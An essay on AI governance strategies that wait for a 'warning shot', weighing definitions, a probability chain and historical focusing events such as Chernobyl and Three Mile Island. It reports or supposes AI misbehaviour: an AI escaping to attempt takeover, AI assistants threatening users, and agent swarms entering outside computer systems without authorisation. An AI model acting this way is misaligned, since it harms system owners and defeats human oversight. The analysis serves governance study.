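# Warning shots and AI governance: strategies that wait for a visible incident

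## What a warning shot is and which strategies count on one

AI governance covers the laws, treaties and company rules under which people build and use artificial intelligence. Many who work on it fear that future AI systems could escape human control or help a small group kill very large numbers of people, and they want governments to restrain AI companies before either happens. Because the worst harms haven't happened yet, they have relied mostly on arguments. Some of them therefore say, and others assume, that arguments alone will not persuade governments to restrain AI but a frightening event will.

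In AI governance, a warning shot is an event that makes a much larger future danger credible to people who doubted it, while there is still time to act. Some strategies count on one as part of their theory of change, the chain of causes by which their backers expect to reach their goal. These backers like to cite the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant as a precedent. States concluded two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the explosion.

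### How big, how many, and does anyone get hurt?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave an early definition in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020). He meant an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people (governments, AI researchers and so on) substantially more worried about existential risk from AI, roughly the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it. By "substantial" he meant that more than half of those who are sceptical or dismissive at the time change their minds. His example was an AI about as clever as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but succeeds only in taking over North Korea.

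He did not think this very plausible. He saw only a narrow range of ability between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too clever to fail at a takeover, and he thought a system in that range would probably realise this and wait. He put the chance that an AI would gamble anyway, get part of the way and fail at about 5%.

A commenter objected that the standard was too strict. COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about worse pandemics, and there might never again be a warning shot for any existential risk that did. The commenter expected more ordinary trouble, such as AI employees that embezzle, AI assistants that threaten their users, and AI soldiers that desert. Kokotajlo conceded that it had been unfair to demand a single event. He wrote that a series of minor events that gradually convinced most sceptics would be just as good and much more likely.

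That seems right about belief but less obviously right about politics. The nearest concept in political science is the focusing event, which is sudden and rare. A slow run of incidents, by contrast, gives people time to get used to each one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calls this "frog boiling" and lists suddenness among the requirements for an effective warning shot.

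Under a different test, also proposed on LessWrong, a warning shot is convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. This test has a different audience from Kokotajlo's and requires more than worry about the danger. Suppose four in five policymakers doubt the danger and an event convinces just over half of the doubters. That would meet Kokotajlo's threshold and leave about 60% of policymakers worried, but many of them might want only more testing or a committee.

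Writers also disagree about whether a warning shot has to hurt anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to build human-level AI, describes the warning shot that others predict as a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quoted by a commenter beneath Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, says that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, and that if something did, people would call it a disaster. He also thinks the whole idea is circular. The event he describes is a near miss, one that could have caused serious harm but did not. Elmore, who campaigns for an international pause in AI development, was alarmed when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, although nothing had gone wrong. Alarm of that kind, caused by seeing what a system can do, is a capability shock.

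A harm, near miss or capability shock counts as a warning shot only if it convinces doubters of the larger danger. Elmore makes the same point about disasters. She thinks they work as warnings only for people who already have some idea of what a disaster would mean.

### What people expect it to bring about

Some strategies count on a warning shot to bring about domestic regulation. The best-known statement of this view comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he saw a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be warranted, but said this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Until then, he advocated limited rules, mainly ones that would help people find out whether stronger rules were needed.

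The evidence Amodei asked for could come without an accident, and he was not hoping for one. His reason for waiting was partly that legislators would refuse to act sooner. He also argued that premature rules provoke a backlash and often miss their target, because nobody yet knows what form the danger will take. This second argument is better than the political one because it would hold even if legislators were willing to act. It is weaker against rules that do not depend on the details of the danger, such as a duty to report accidents, and Amodei supported transparency laws of that kind.

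By June, Amodei thought the evidence had come. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious a threat such systems pose to computer security. He now asked for mandatory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block their release, modelled on aviation safety. He still deferred harsher measures until AI resembles nuclear material more than aeroplanes. His first condition had been met, but he had set a higher one for the next step. One can defend this as fitting the rules to the danger, but he runs a company that the rules would bind, and he himself worried that the early government actions were at least a year behind the technology.

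Others want developers to change their conduct, with or without a law. Amodei is again the clearest case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly. He cited AI's growing part in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and called for coordination among companies and then among governments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

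This version can work with a less dramatic event than the others because the event only has to frighten a handful of executives, who can read the technical details. One commenter on Elmore's post went further and called it a mistake to value accidents for the political will they create. On this view, engineers need a real failure to analyze, as American air-crash investigators do. The weakness of this version is that a company can drop a voluntary practice when a competitor pulls ahead, and Amodei wanted governments to require the evaluators at other companies too. By November he was again proposing legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He still thought a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

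The most demanding version of the strategy is a worldwide halt by international agreement. Barnett and Scher (2025) propose one that could last decades in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of building AI much smarter than people. They say the political will for a halt does not exist, so they ask governments to build the technical and legal means of halting first, an "Off Switch", and to use it if and when the will appears. Their plan does not require a disaster, but if the will is to come from one, the disaster would have to move rival governments to act together and to adopt a measure that outlasts the fright by many years. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also favours a halt, but concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response,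 so nobody should wait for one.

Some people openly hope for a warning shot. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has said "I hope this year we get a warning shot", and that he hoped something bad would happen that AI had undeniably caused. Elmore writes that she cannot count how often people on her own side have told her "we just have to hope for warning shots". She finds this callous, and also lazy, because they are hoping for public support that nobody has had to work for. A commenter suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead, which removes the moral discomfort but does not resolve the strategic question.

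### The chain and its arithmetic

Whatever the goal, four things have to go right. An event must happen while there is still time to act (call this *E*). It must become known outside the circle of people who were there (*K*). Those who learn of it must read it as a warning of something larger (*W*). And it must meet a policy that is ready, which the people with the power to do so then adopt (*A*). The probability that the strategy works is then

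$$P(\text{success}) = P(E)\times P(K\mid E)\times P(W\mid E,K)\times P(A\mid E,K,W)$$

where the upright bar means "given that". The last factor, for instance, is the chance of adoption given that an event has come in time, is known and has alarmed people.

If each of the four steps had a probability of 0.6, an illustrative figure not based on evidence, the product would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.13. The whole chain would fail about seven times in eight, even though each step is more likely than not. For even odds overall, each step would need a probability of about 0.84.

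One forecaster in an online discussion worked through a similar chain, calling the numbers very rough. The forecaster gave a 75% chance that at least one warning shot happens, 50% that people worried about AI have a good plan for it, 35% that they have the influence to get the plan carried out, and 5% that the plan then makes the difference between catastrophe and a flourishing future. The product is about 0.7%. The final 5%, the chance that the policy works once adopted, lowers the result the most. Without it the product is 13%, which happens to match the example above. The forecast has no separate factor for whether the event becomes known.

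*Warning shots for AI existential risk* divides the requirements further, into eight criteria. An event must be likely and timely, which together make up *E*. Suddenness, surprise, attribution to AI and hostility towards further AI development all bear mainly on *W*, and the availability of a response belongs to *A*. The remaining criterion is that the event be visceral, meaning that it makes an impression and is noticed. This criterion is the closest of the eight to *K*, and it describes events that happen in public view.

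Multiplying the four probabilities is exact only if each is conditional on the ones before it. Multiplying four separately estimated averages gives the wrong answer because the links are not independent. Suppose governments are equally likely to be attentive or inattentive to AI. Under an attentive government, *K*, *W* and *A* each have a probability of 0.9, because such a government requires disclosure, employs people who understand what they read, and has a bill already drafted. Under an inattentive one, each has a probability of 0.3. The average for each link is still 0.6, but the chance of getting all three is 0.38, not the 0.22 obtained by multiplying the averages, and the probability of the whole chain rises from 0.13 to about 0.23.

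Severity has the opposite effect. A mild event may come early but convince nobody, while a terrible one convinces nearly everybody but may come too late. Suppose mild events have a 0.9 chance of being in time and a 0.3 chance of being convincing, severe events have the reverse, and the two kinds are equally common. Both averages are again 0.6, and multiplying them would suggest a 0.36 chance of an event that is both timely and convincing, but the true figure is 0.27. This is a weaker version of Kokotajlo's narrow range.

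If an event comes in time, the other three links, at 0.6 each, all succeed about 22% of the time. Three such events would give the strategy slightly better than even odds if their outcomes were independent, but they are unlikely to be. If the first event came to nothing because no bill was ready, or because the company involved kept quiet, the next will probably fail for the same reason, and its audience will already have heard a similar warning.

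### Events inside the developers

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains the most capable AI models. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, before or without public release, for instance to write code or help build the next model. Amodei regards using models to help build the next ones as the main reason AI has been advancing so much faster since the summer of 2026.

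The Chernobyl comparison makes it easy to overlook *K*, the chance that an event becomes known. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days after the explosion, before Moscow had admitted anything. An AI system that misbehaves on its developer's own machines may leave no trace anywhere else. If companies run their newest models internally first, the first alarming events may well happen there too, with only employees as witnesses. The company would hold the only records and have commercial and legal reasons to say little. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* raises the same worry about a customer who misuses a model to make a pathogen, because the provider holds the evidence and may prefer to conceal it. The agent intrusions of 2026, in which AI agents under training, test or use by developers entered outside computer systems without permission, at least had victims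 who could notice. However alarming an internal event is to those who see it, lowering the chance that it becomes known from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the illustrative product from 0.13 to about 0.04.

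## How a disaster leads to domestic safety law

For about forty years, political scientists have studied the last step in this chain, from a known and alarming event to an adopted policy. Most of the research below is American, and nearly all of it concerns disasters that everybody could see.

### Three streams and a window

The usual starting point is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. He interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy to find out why some issues get the government's attention and others don't. He concluded that policymaking consists of three streams of activity, which run simultaneously and independently, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains.

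The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. Policymakers may notice a condition because a statistic gets worse, an existing programme is visibly failing, or a disaster happens. The solution stream (Kingdon called it the policy stream) contains the proposals that people inside and outside government have worked out, often before anybody wanted them. The politics stream covers who holds office, what interest groups want, and the national mood (what elected politicians believe the public wants).

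A policy window is a short period in which all three can come together. Somebody still has to join them, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They have put time and money into a proposal and are looking for a problem to attach it to. After a disaster, they argue that it would not have happened, or would have done less damage, if their proposal had been law. If the people in office are willing, the proposal has a chance of becoming law until attention moves on.

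A solution therefore usually has to exist before people notice the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can develop a solution, and that most windows close before anyone uses them. The share that close unused would be hard to measure reliably, since unused windows leave little evidence. But if Cairney and Zahariadis are roughly right, the illustrative 0.6 for adoption in the previous section was too high. Adoption needs both a ready solution and political support. If each has a probability of 0.6 and they are independent, the probability of adoption drops to 0.36 and that of the whole chain drops from 0.13 to about 0.08.

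Kingdon's framework is better for analyzing past cases than for forecasting. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard accounts of his theory. Only 334 had abstracts stating that they applied it. Critics complain that researchers who do apply it use the same terms but define them differently. Terms this loose make it tempting to attribute any failed reform, after the fact, to a missing stream.

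### Birkland's definition, clause by clause

Kingdon also defined focusing events loosely, including disasters, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, wanted events he could count, and in 1997 he published a narrower definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, reproduces it in full.

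First, the event must be sudden. DeLeo and colleagues judge that Covid-19 does not meet this requirement, because it built up over weeks and experts had long expected something like it. It still profoundly affected what Congress and the American press talked about, so an event can dominate the agenda without meeting the definition. Suddenness also makes it easier for officials to support a change, because they escape some of the blame for a disaster if they can say that nobody could have foreseen it.

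The disaster must also be relatively rare, because specialists in a field where disasters are common already know most of what they could learn from another one.

Under Birkland's definition, the event must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The second criterion covers near misses, and arguably capability shocks, so the definition does not settle whether a warning shot has to hurt anyone.

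The harm must be concentrated in a particular place or community, or be capable of it. This is why plane crashes get more political attention than car crashes, although flying is safer. The transport experts Kingdon interviewed brought up air accidents only in 1979, after an airliner had collided with a small plane over San Diego the previous autumn and a DC-10 had crashed in Chicago that spring. This condition is a problem for people worried about human extinction, which would have no particular victims, so the warning event itself would need to have them.

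Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event "virtually simultaneously". This matters because specialists in government and industry normally handle most issues among themselves. If they hear of an accident first, they can agree on a cause, choose a remedy and deal with the problem before the public hears of it. When everyone hears at once, critics can offer a rival explanation while reporters are still asking what happened.

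A disaster's influence can depend on the technology available to show it. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, attributes part of the influence of the 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska to live television pictures of oiled animals in a pristine wilderness. He wonders whether the same spill would have mattered as much twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not have sent such pictures so easily.

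An incident that only an AI developer's staff know about could meet every other clause of the definition of a focusing event and still not be one. If the developer announced it months later, the news might come as a shock, but the developer would have had those months to prepare its account.

Birkland calls events that meet the definition *potential* focusing events. He can judge how much attention they draw only from their effects, which he looks for over the following two years. This limits how useful the theory is for planning.

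### What he measured

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured how congressional attention to each subject changed around the events. He compared these changes with each event's size, such as the number of deaths or the value of damaged property, and its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. He also looked at who testified before congressional committees and what they talked about.

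*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most of the events it studied changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, but the politics that followed depended heavily on who was already organised. A community of seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had much less of a community like this, and discussion after them leaned towards relief money. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental groups testified more often than before and named particular spills. Oil companies testified less, and when they did, they spoke of oil spills in general. Congress then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which ended a long legislative deadlock.

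These are measures of attention, and passing a law takes more than attention. Birkland points out that his early models measured how much people talked about an event but ignored what they said. More importantly, he no longer assumes that an event will reveal its real causes and so narrow the debate about what to do. He now thinks a big event often widens that debate, because everyone with a favourite proposal finds a way to connect it to the event.

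The attacks of 11 September 2001 may have changed his mind about this, and they are at least his best example. The hijackers had carried weapons through airport security and entered cockpits whose doors did not lock. Congress later dealt with both weaknesses. But the USA Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks, consisted mainly of criminal-justice and surveillance powers, many of which the political right had wanted for years. The official commission on the attacks began work more than a year later and reported in 2004, after Congress had also created the Department of Homeland Security.

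People who count on a warning shot need it to cause alarm. They also need lawmakers to take up their proposal, but a frightened legislature may well take up someone else's.

### Long stillness and sudden movement

Policy windows are rare partly because governments can't attend to everything. This is the basis of punctuated-equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed from long histories of American policy. They found that policy in most fields hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal at once.

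*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes how the same institutions can produce both stability and sudden change. Separate groups of specialists handle thousands of issues, making small adjustments out of public view. Sometimes a single interest dominates such a group and benefits from an attractive public image, as civilian nuclear power did when people associated it with progress and expertise. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. It dampens pressure for change much as a thermostat dampens changes in temperature.

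Congress and the president, by contrast, can deal with only a few prominent issues at a time. When an issue reaches them, newcomers join the debate, and most of them want policy to change. Press coverage prompts hearings, hearings prompt more coverage, and a modest disturbance can lead to a large change. In the late 1960s, for instance, news coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime bill in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after which attention moved to other issues.

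The institutions that lawmakers create during a burst of attention often outlast it, so a short window can have long effects. This is encouraging for the warning-shot strategy, but it is less clear whether a window needs a single shock to open. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile that may collapse after a heavy blow or after many small additions. DeLeo and colleagues report research in which one-off events tended not to open windows, while accumulated experience did. That supports Kokotajlo's series of minor events against the fear of "frog boiling". Both ideas can be true, though, because small incidents may wear down confidence in the existing policy while a sudden one brings the issue to the president.

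### The medicine that killed 105 people

In 1937, the main American drug law was the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. It prohibited adulterated and mislabelled medicines, but nobody had to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. Reformers in Franklin Roosevelt's administration had been trying to replace the law since 1933. Senator Royal Copeland, a physician from New York, repeatedly redrafted their bill against opposition from medicine makers and advertisers, but Congress still hadn't enacted it.

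Sulfanilamide was a new and effective treatment for streptococcal infections, sold as a tablet or powder. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid, and its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical also used as antifreeze. No law required a toxicity test, and the company checked the mixture, which it called Elixir Sulfanilamide, only for flavour, appearance and smell. It made 240 gallons and began shipping them in September 1937.

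Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association in October, and newspapers and radio stations soon carried warnings. Of 353 patients known to have taken the elixir, 105 died, 34 of them children. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went from pharmacy to pharmacy and recovered more than 234 gallons, but the less than six gallons they didn't recover had caused all of these deaths.

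The FDA could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only on a technicality. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it didn't, so it was mislabelled. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

All three streams were now in place. The problem was easy to explain. Massengill's owner denied responsibility, but he was in no position to define the problem because his customers had died under the care of doctors who did not work for him. A bill was already before Congress, its sponsors were still pushing it, and the president's party had large majorities in both houses. Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports.

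The elixir deaths helped the bill pass and also changed its contents. The bill already had sponsors and a place in the legislative queue in 1937, but the earlier drafts did not require companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Legislators added that requirement, the Act's most important safety clause, because of the disaster, and gave the FDA 60 days to object.

That clause is also the best reason to think the deaths mattered, because it's hard to see where the safety requirement would have come from without the elixir. Some version of the bill might have passed anyway, since Congress had removed one of the main obstacles in March 1938 by passing a separate law that settled a long quarrel over who should police advertising.

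### Three Mile Island

The second accident did much less damage. Early on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began to lose cooling. A valve stuck open, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. The plant released very little radiation, and nobody died at the time. The same kind of valve failure had occurred at an Ohio plant in 1977 without the consequences that followed at Three Mile Island.

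This time, the news was out within hours. The operating company and officials contradicted one another for days, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October and put more of the blame on people and organisations than on equipment. Operators were poorly trained, control rooms were confusing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had paid too little attention to how people actually ran the plants. The NRC tightened its requirements on training, emergency planning and control-room design. Congress legislated on emergency plans in 1980, but because the NRC already existed, it could make many of the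 changes under the powers it had.

The Kemeny Commission also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979, nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It wrote operating standards, sent teams to inspect plants, and tracked each plant's performance so that executives could compare their plants with others. The pressure to improve came largely from peers. Companies had good reason to accept it, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. They also mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help a badly run plant improve without losing customers to it. AI developers also risk losing public support after one another's accidents, but they compete for customers.

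Three Mile Island probably sped up changes already under way in American nuclear power, although many people believe it destroyed the industry. Baumgartner and Jones, whose work Birkland cites, found that the industry's policy monopoly had collapsed by 1974, as its public image shifted from cheap energy to danger. That year, Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and created the NRC.

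The nuclear industry offered its own interpretation of the Three Mile Island accident, despite the accident's visibility. Nuclear companies were far keener to discuss it in Congress than oil companies later were to discuss the *Exxon Valdez*. They called it a success because the plant's layers of protection had prevented a catastrophe. That was a respectable argument, since there were no bodies and no visible damage. An AI company whose safeguards stopped a dangerous system at the last moment could make the same argument. Because of the publicity, the nuclear industry had to argue its case before Congress and a presidential commission, and its interpretation did not settle the matter.

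### Sandy Hook

On 14 December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The shooting had every feature of a focusing event. It was sudden and terrible, it struck one small community, and the whole country knew about it within hours. Even so, Congress passed no major gun law at the time.

The solution stream already contained long-standing proposals to extend background checks to more gun sales. It also contained a ban on many semi-automatic weapons, which had been federal law from 1994 to 2004. President Barack Obama supported both, and polls found that roughly nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on all buyers. In April 2013, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for a compromise on background checks, six votes short of the 60 it needed. The weapons ban got 40 votes. The Republican-controlled House of Representatives never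 voted on either.

The obstacle could instead lie in the problem stream, where people may disagree about what caused the disaster. Birkland and the political scientist Regina Lawrence studied the debate after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School and found people blaming guns, video games, music, parents and much else. Congress ended up with harsher penalties and money for school security, partly because the Constitution gives it little power over entertainment or the running of schools. DeLeo and colleagues note that in such bitter disputes, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem to keep the other's off the agenda.

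In 2013 the missing stream was politics, which in Kingdon's sense includes the balance of parties and the strength of organised interests as well as the public mood. Opponents of gun control had enough senators to block a bill that most voters liked. Confusion about causes can't be the main explanation, because a majority of senators had agreed on a cause and a remedy.

The states offer a rough check on this because they had all seen the same event and could draw on the same proposals. New York passed stricter gun laws in January 2013, and Colorado and Connecticut followed by early April. All three had Democratic governors. Democrats also controlled the legislatures of Colorado and Connecticut, while a coalition of Republicans and breakaway Democrats ran New York's senate. Congress passed its first major gun-safety law in almost thirty years in June 2022, a month after another gunman killed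 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

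## When a shock produces an international agreement

A treaty generally binds only the states that agree to it, whereas a legislature can impose a law on people who voted against it. A country that expects to lose from an agreement can stay out, and if it is one of the few that matter, the others may see little point in going ahead. If an agreement needs three governments and each has an independent 0.6 chance of accepting it, the chance that all three accept is about 0.22. Real governments' decisions aren't independent, because they watch one another, but one refusal can still be enough to prevent an agreement. Treaties also have to get through domestic politics. In the United States, ratification takes two-thirds of the senators present, usually more than the 60 votes that the gun bill failed to reach after Sandy Hook.

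One comparison of past crises, written for people in AI governance, asks which shocks have led to agreements anyway. It covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole, and the SARS, Ebola and COVID-19 epidemics. Its author concludes that an agreement is more likely under five conditions:

- An institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists, so it can call governments together and draft a text quickly.
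- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' interests are close enough to overcome their rivalries.
- A workable technical or policy remedy is available.

The last two resemble Kingdon's politics and solution streams. The first rarely comes up in domestic politics, because a country already has a legislature and usually a regulator.

The author chose six cases that were well documented, often cited in debates about AI, and different in outcome. This is a sensible way to get ideas but not to test them. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so six cases can't show which conditions an agreement needs. The author also drew the conditions from the same cases used to illustrate them, and calls the result a rough map that shouldn't be used as a predictive model. A shock also isn't always necessary. Governments concluded the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and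 the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without waiting for a disaster in either place.

### Chernobyl, hour by hour

The fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. Soviet officials made no public announcement that weekend. They later disclosed that mass evacuations had not started until 36 hours after the explosion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Cite Local Officials’ Misjudgment* (1986).

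On Monday morning, radiation monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden went off as employees who had crossed open ground passed them. Forsmark's managers found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings, but they evacuated everyone not needed to run the plant. According to *Chernobyl* (1986), a report by the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, the institute heard from Forsmark at about 10 a.m. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast then reported abnormal radiation, as did Finland and Denmark.

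Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of very sensitive air samplers to check whether countries were obeying nuclear test bans. It learned of the alarm at 12.15 p.m. and analyzed its latest Stockholm sample. The proportions of different radioactive substances showed that there had been a reactor accident. Wind data, which arrived automatically every morning, showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the Swedes had ruled out their own reactors and had a list of five candidate sites, including Chernobyl. According to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*, suspicion first fell on a plant in Lithuania because it was much closer to Sweden.

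It took about three hours to get from an unexplained alarm to a short list. Sweden could do this because it had built the instruments long before, for another purpose. It also had some 25 ground stations dating from the era of atmospheric weapons tests. Radiation had begun to rise at some of them on Sunday, a day before anyone raised the alarm.

The Soviet leadership discussed the accident on the same Monday. According to the minutes, which the National Security Archive published in translation as *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), the head of the KGB said that only a small circle of people knew about it. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted a quick statement, and nobody in the minutes opposed one. But a source told the Los Angeles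 Times in June that most of those present had decided to say as little as possible. The government's statement that evening was 42 words long, which is consistent with the source's account.

Ukrinform's *Chornobyl* credits foreign pressure, saying Moscow ignored Swedish diplomatic enquiries until Sweden threatened to take the matter further. The minutes do not mention Sweden, so it's hard to tell how much that threat mattered. But Dobrynin's remark shows that at least one person at the meeting assumed foreigners would find out.

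### Two treaties in five months

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body affiliated with the United Nations, promotes nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its governing board decided on 21 May to have two treaties drafted. Experts from 62 states worked on them from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately.

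The first treaty was based on guidelines for reporting nuclear accidents that the IAEA had published in 1984 and the Soviet Union had helped to write, according to the Los Angeles Times article *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The IAEA had also prepared guidelines on emergency assistance, the subject of the second treaty. The reporting guidelines had not produced a prompt warning in April 1986. When reporters asked whether the new treaty would have done any better, Hans Blix, the agency's head, answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

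Governments probably could not have reached agreement in five months without the IAEA. During the Cold War, neither bloc would have readily attended a conference called by the other, but the Soviet Union already belonged to the agency and knew its procedures. Negotiators spent nine years on the United Nations treaty on the law of the sea, though it was far more complicated. Even the 1997 treaty banning landmines, a model of fast diplomacy, took about 14 months.

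Governments agreed quickly on the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* partly because it required little of them. Blix called it "the common denominator that was achievable today". Under the Centre for International Law's text of the treaty, a state must report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. Reporting any other nuclear accident is voluntary, so the United States would almost certainly not have had to report Three Mile Island. A state can also give other governments information in confidence. The Netherlands asked countries to report, voluntarily, every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference sent that and similar proposals to the board for later discussion.

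Because the trigger is narrow, the new rule might not have covered Chernobyl itself. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said the announcement was late because officials had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. If so, they could have stayed silent for the same two days without knowingly breaking the rule. His explanation is hard to accept for the Monday, because the minutes show that one participant mentioned that the cloud had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before, and another that it was moving south and west.

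The second treaty set procedures for requesting and giving emergency aid. Neither treaty set rules for building or running reactors. Governments adopted a convention covering those only in 1994, and it relied mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. Nuclear operators had founded a worldwide association in 1989 that borrowed the American industry's system of peer inspections. The Soviet Union refused to consider compensating West European countries for contaminated food. Chernobyl is a good precedent for a duty to warn neighbouring countries. It gives much less support to the worldwide halt that Barnett and Scher propose, because Blix found almost no interest among the agency's members in giving up nuclear power.

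The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan got the same top rating on the international severity scale as Chernobyl, but it led to a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on the safety of new and existing reactors, which didn't win enough support, and in 2015 governments adopted a declaration instead. The IAEA already existed and the source of the radiation was clear, so those two conditions aren't enough to produce a binding agreement. One reason may be that states had already concluded the easy treaties after Chernobyl.

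### Who could detect an AI accident from abroad?

Fallout from Chernobyl harmed neighbouring countries, which gave them a reason to demand a treaty. It also let them establish, without Soviet help, that something had gone wrong.

The closest equivalent in AI to the radioactive fallout that reached Sweden is probably the record of activity on a computer that an AI agent has broken into. The computer's owner, who may be in another country, can inspect that record without asking the developer. OpenAI's agents have already got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. But such a record may show only that somebody connected from a rented server. It might not show that the intruder was an AI, which model it was, or whether its developer had lost control of it. Sweden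 could compare radioactive substances and trace the wind. Investigators of a computer intrusion also have technical clues, but an intruder can delete or fake them.

If somebody used AI to design a pathogen, foreign laboratories could detect and sequence it, but the sequence might not show how AI was involved. Researchers can test a released model's behaviour in any country where it is available, which is some help. But if a model misbehaved only on its developer's own machines, outside laboratories and researchers couldn't observe it. Foreign governments would have to depend on the company, its employees or spies for information, unless they had agreed on some form of inspection beforehand.

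### The ozone hole and an unproved cause

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, were a threat to it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then goes through a cycle:

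$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}, \qquad \mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule (O₃). The second releases the chlorine atom, which can do the same again thousands of times.

CFC makers lobbied against broad regulation for about a decade. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. The United Nations Environment Programme, under Mostafa Tolba, brought governments together to negotiate. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The convention committed them to share research and allowed for later protocols, but it didn't restrict CFCs.

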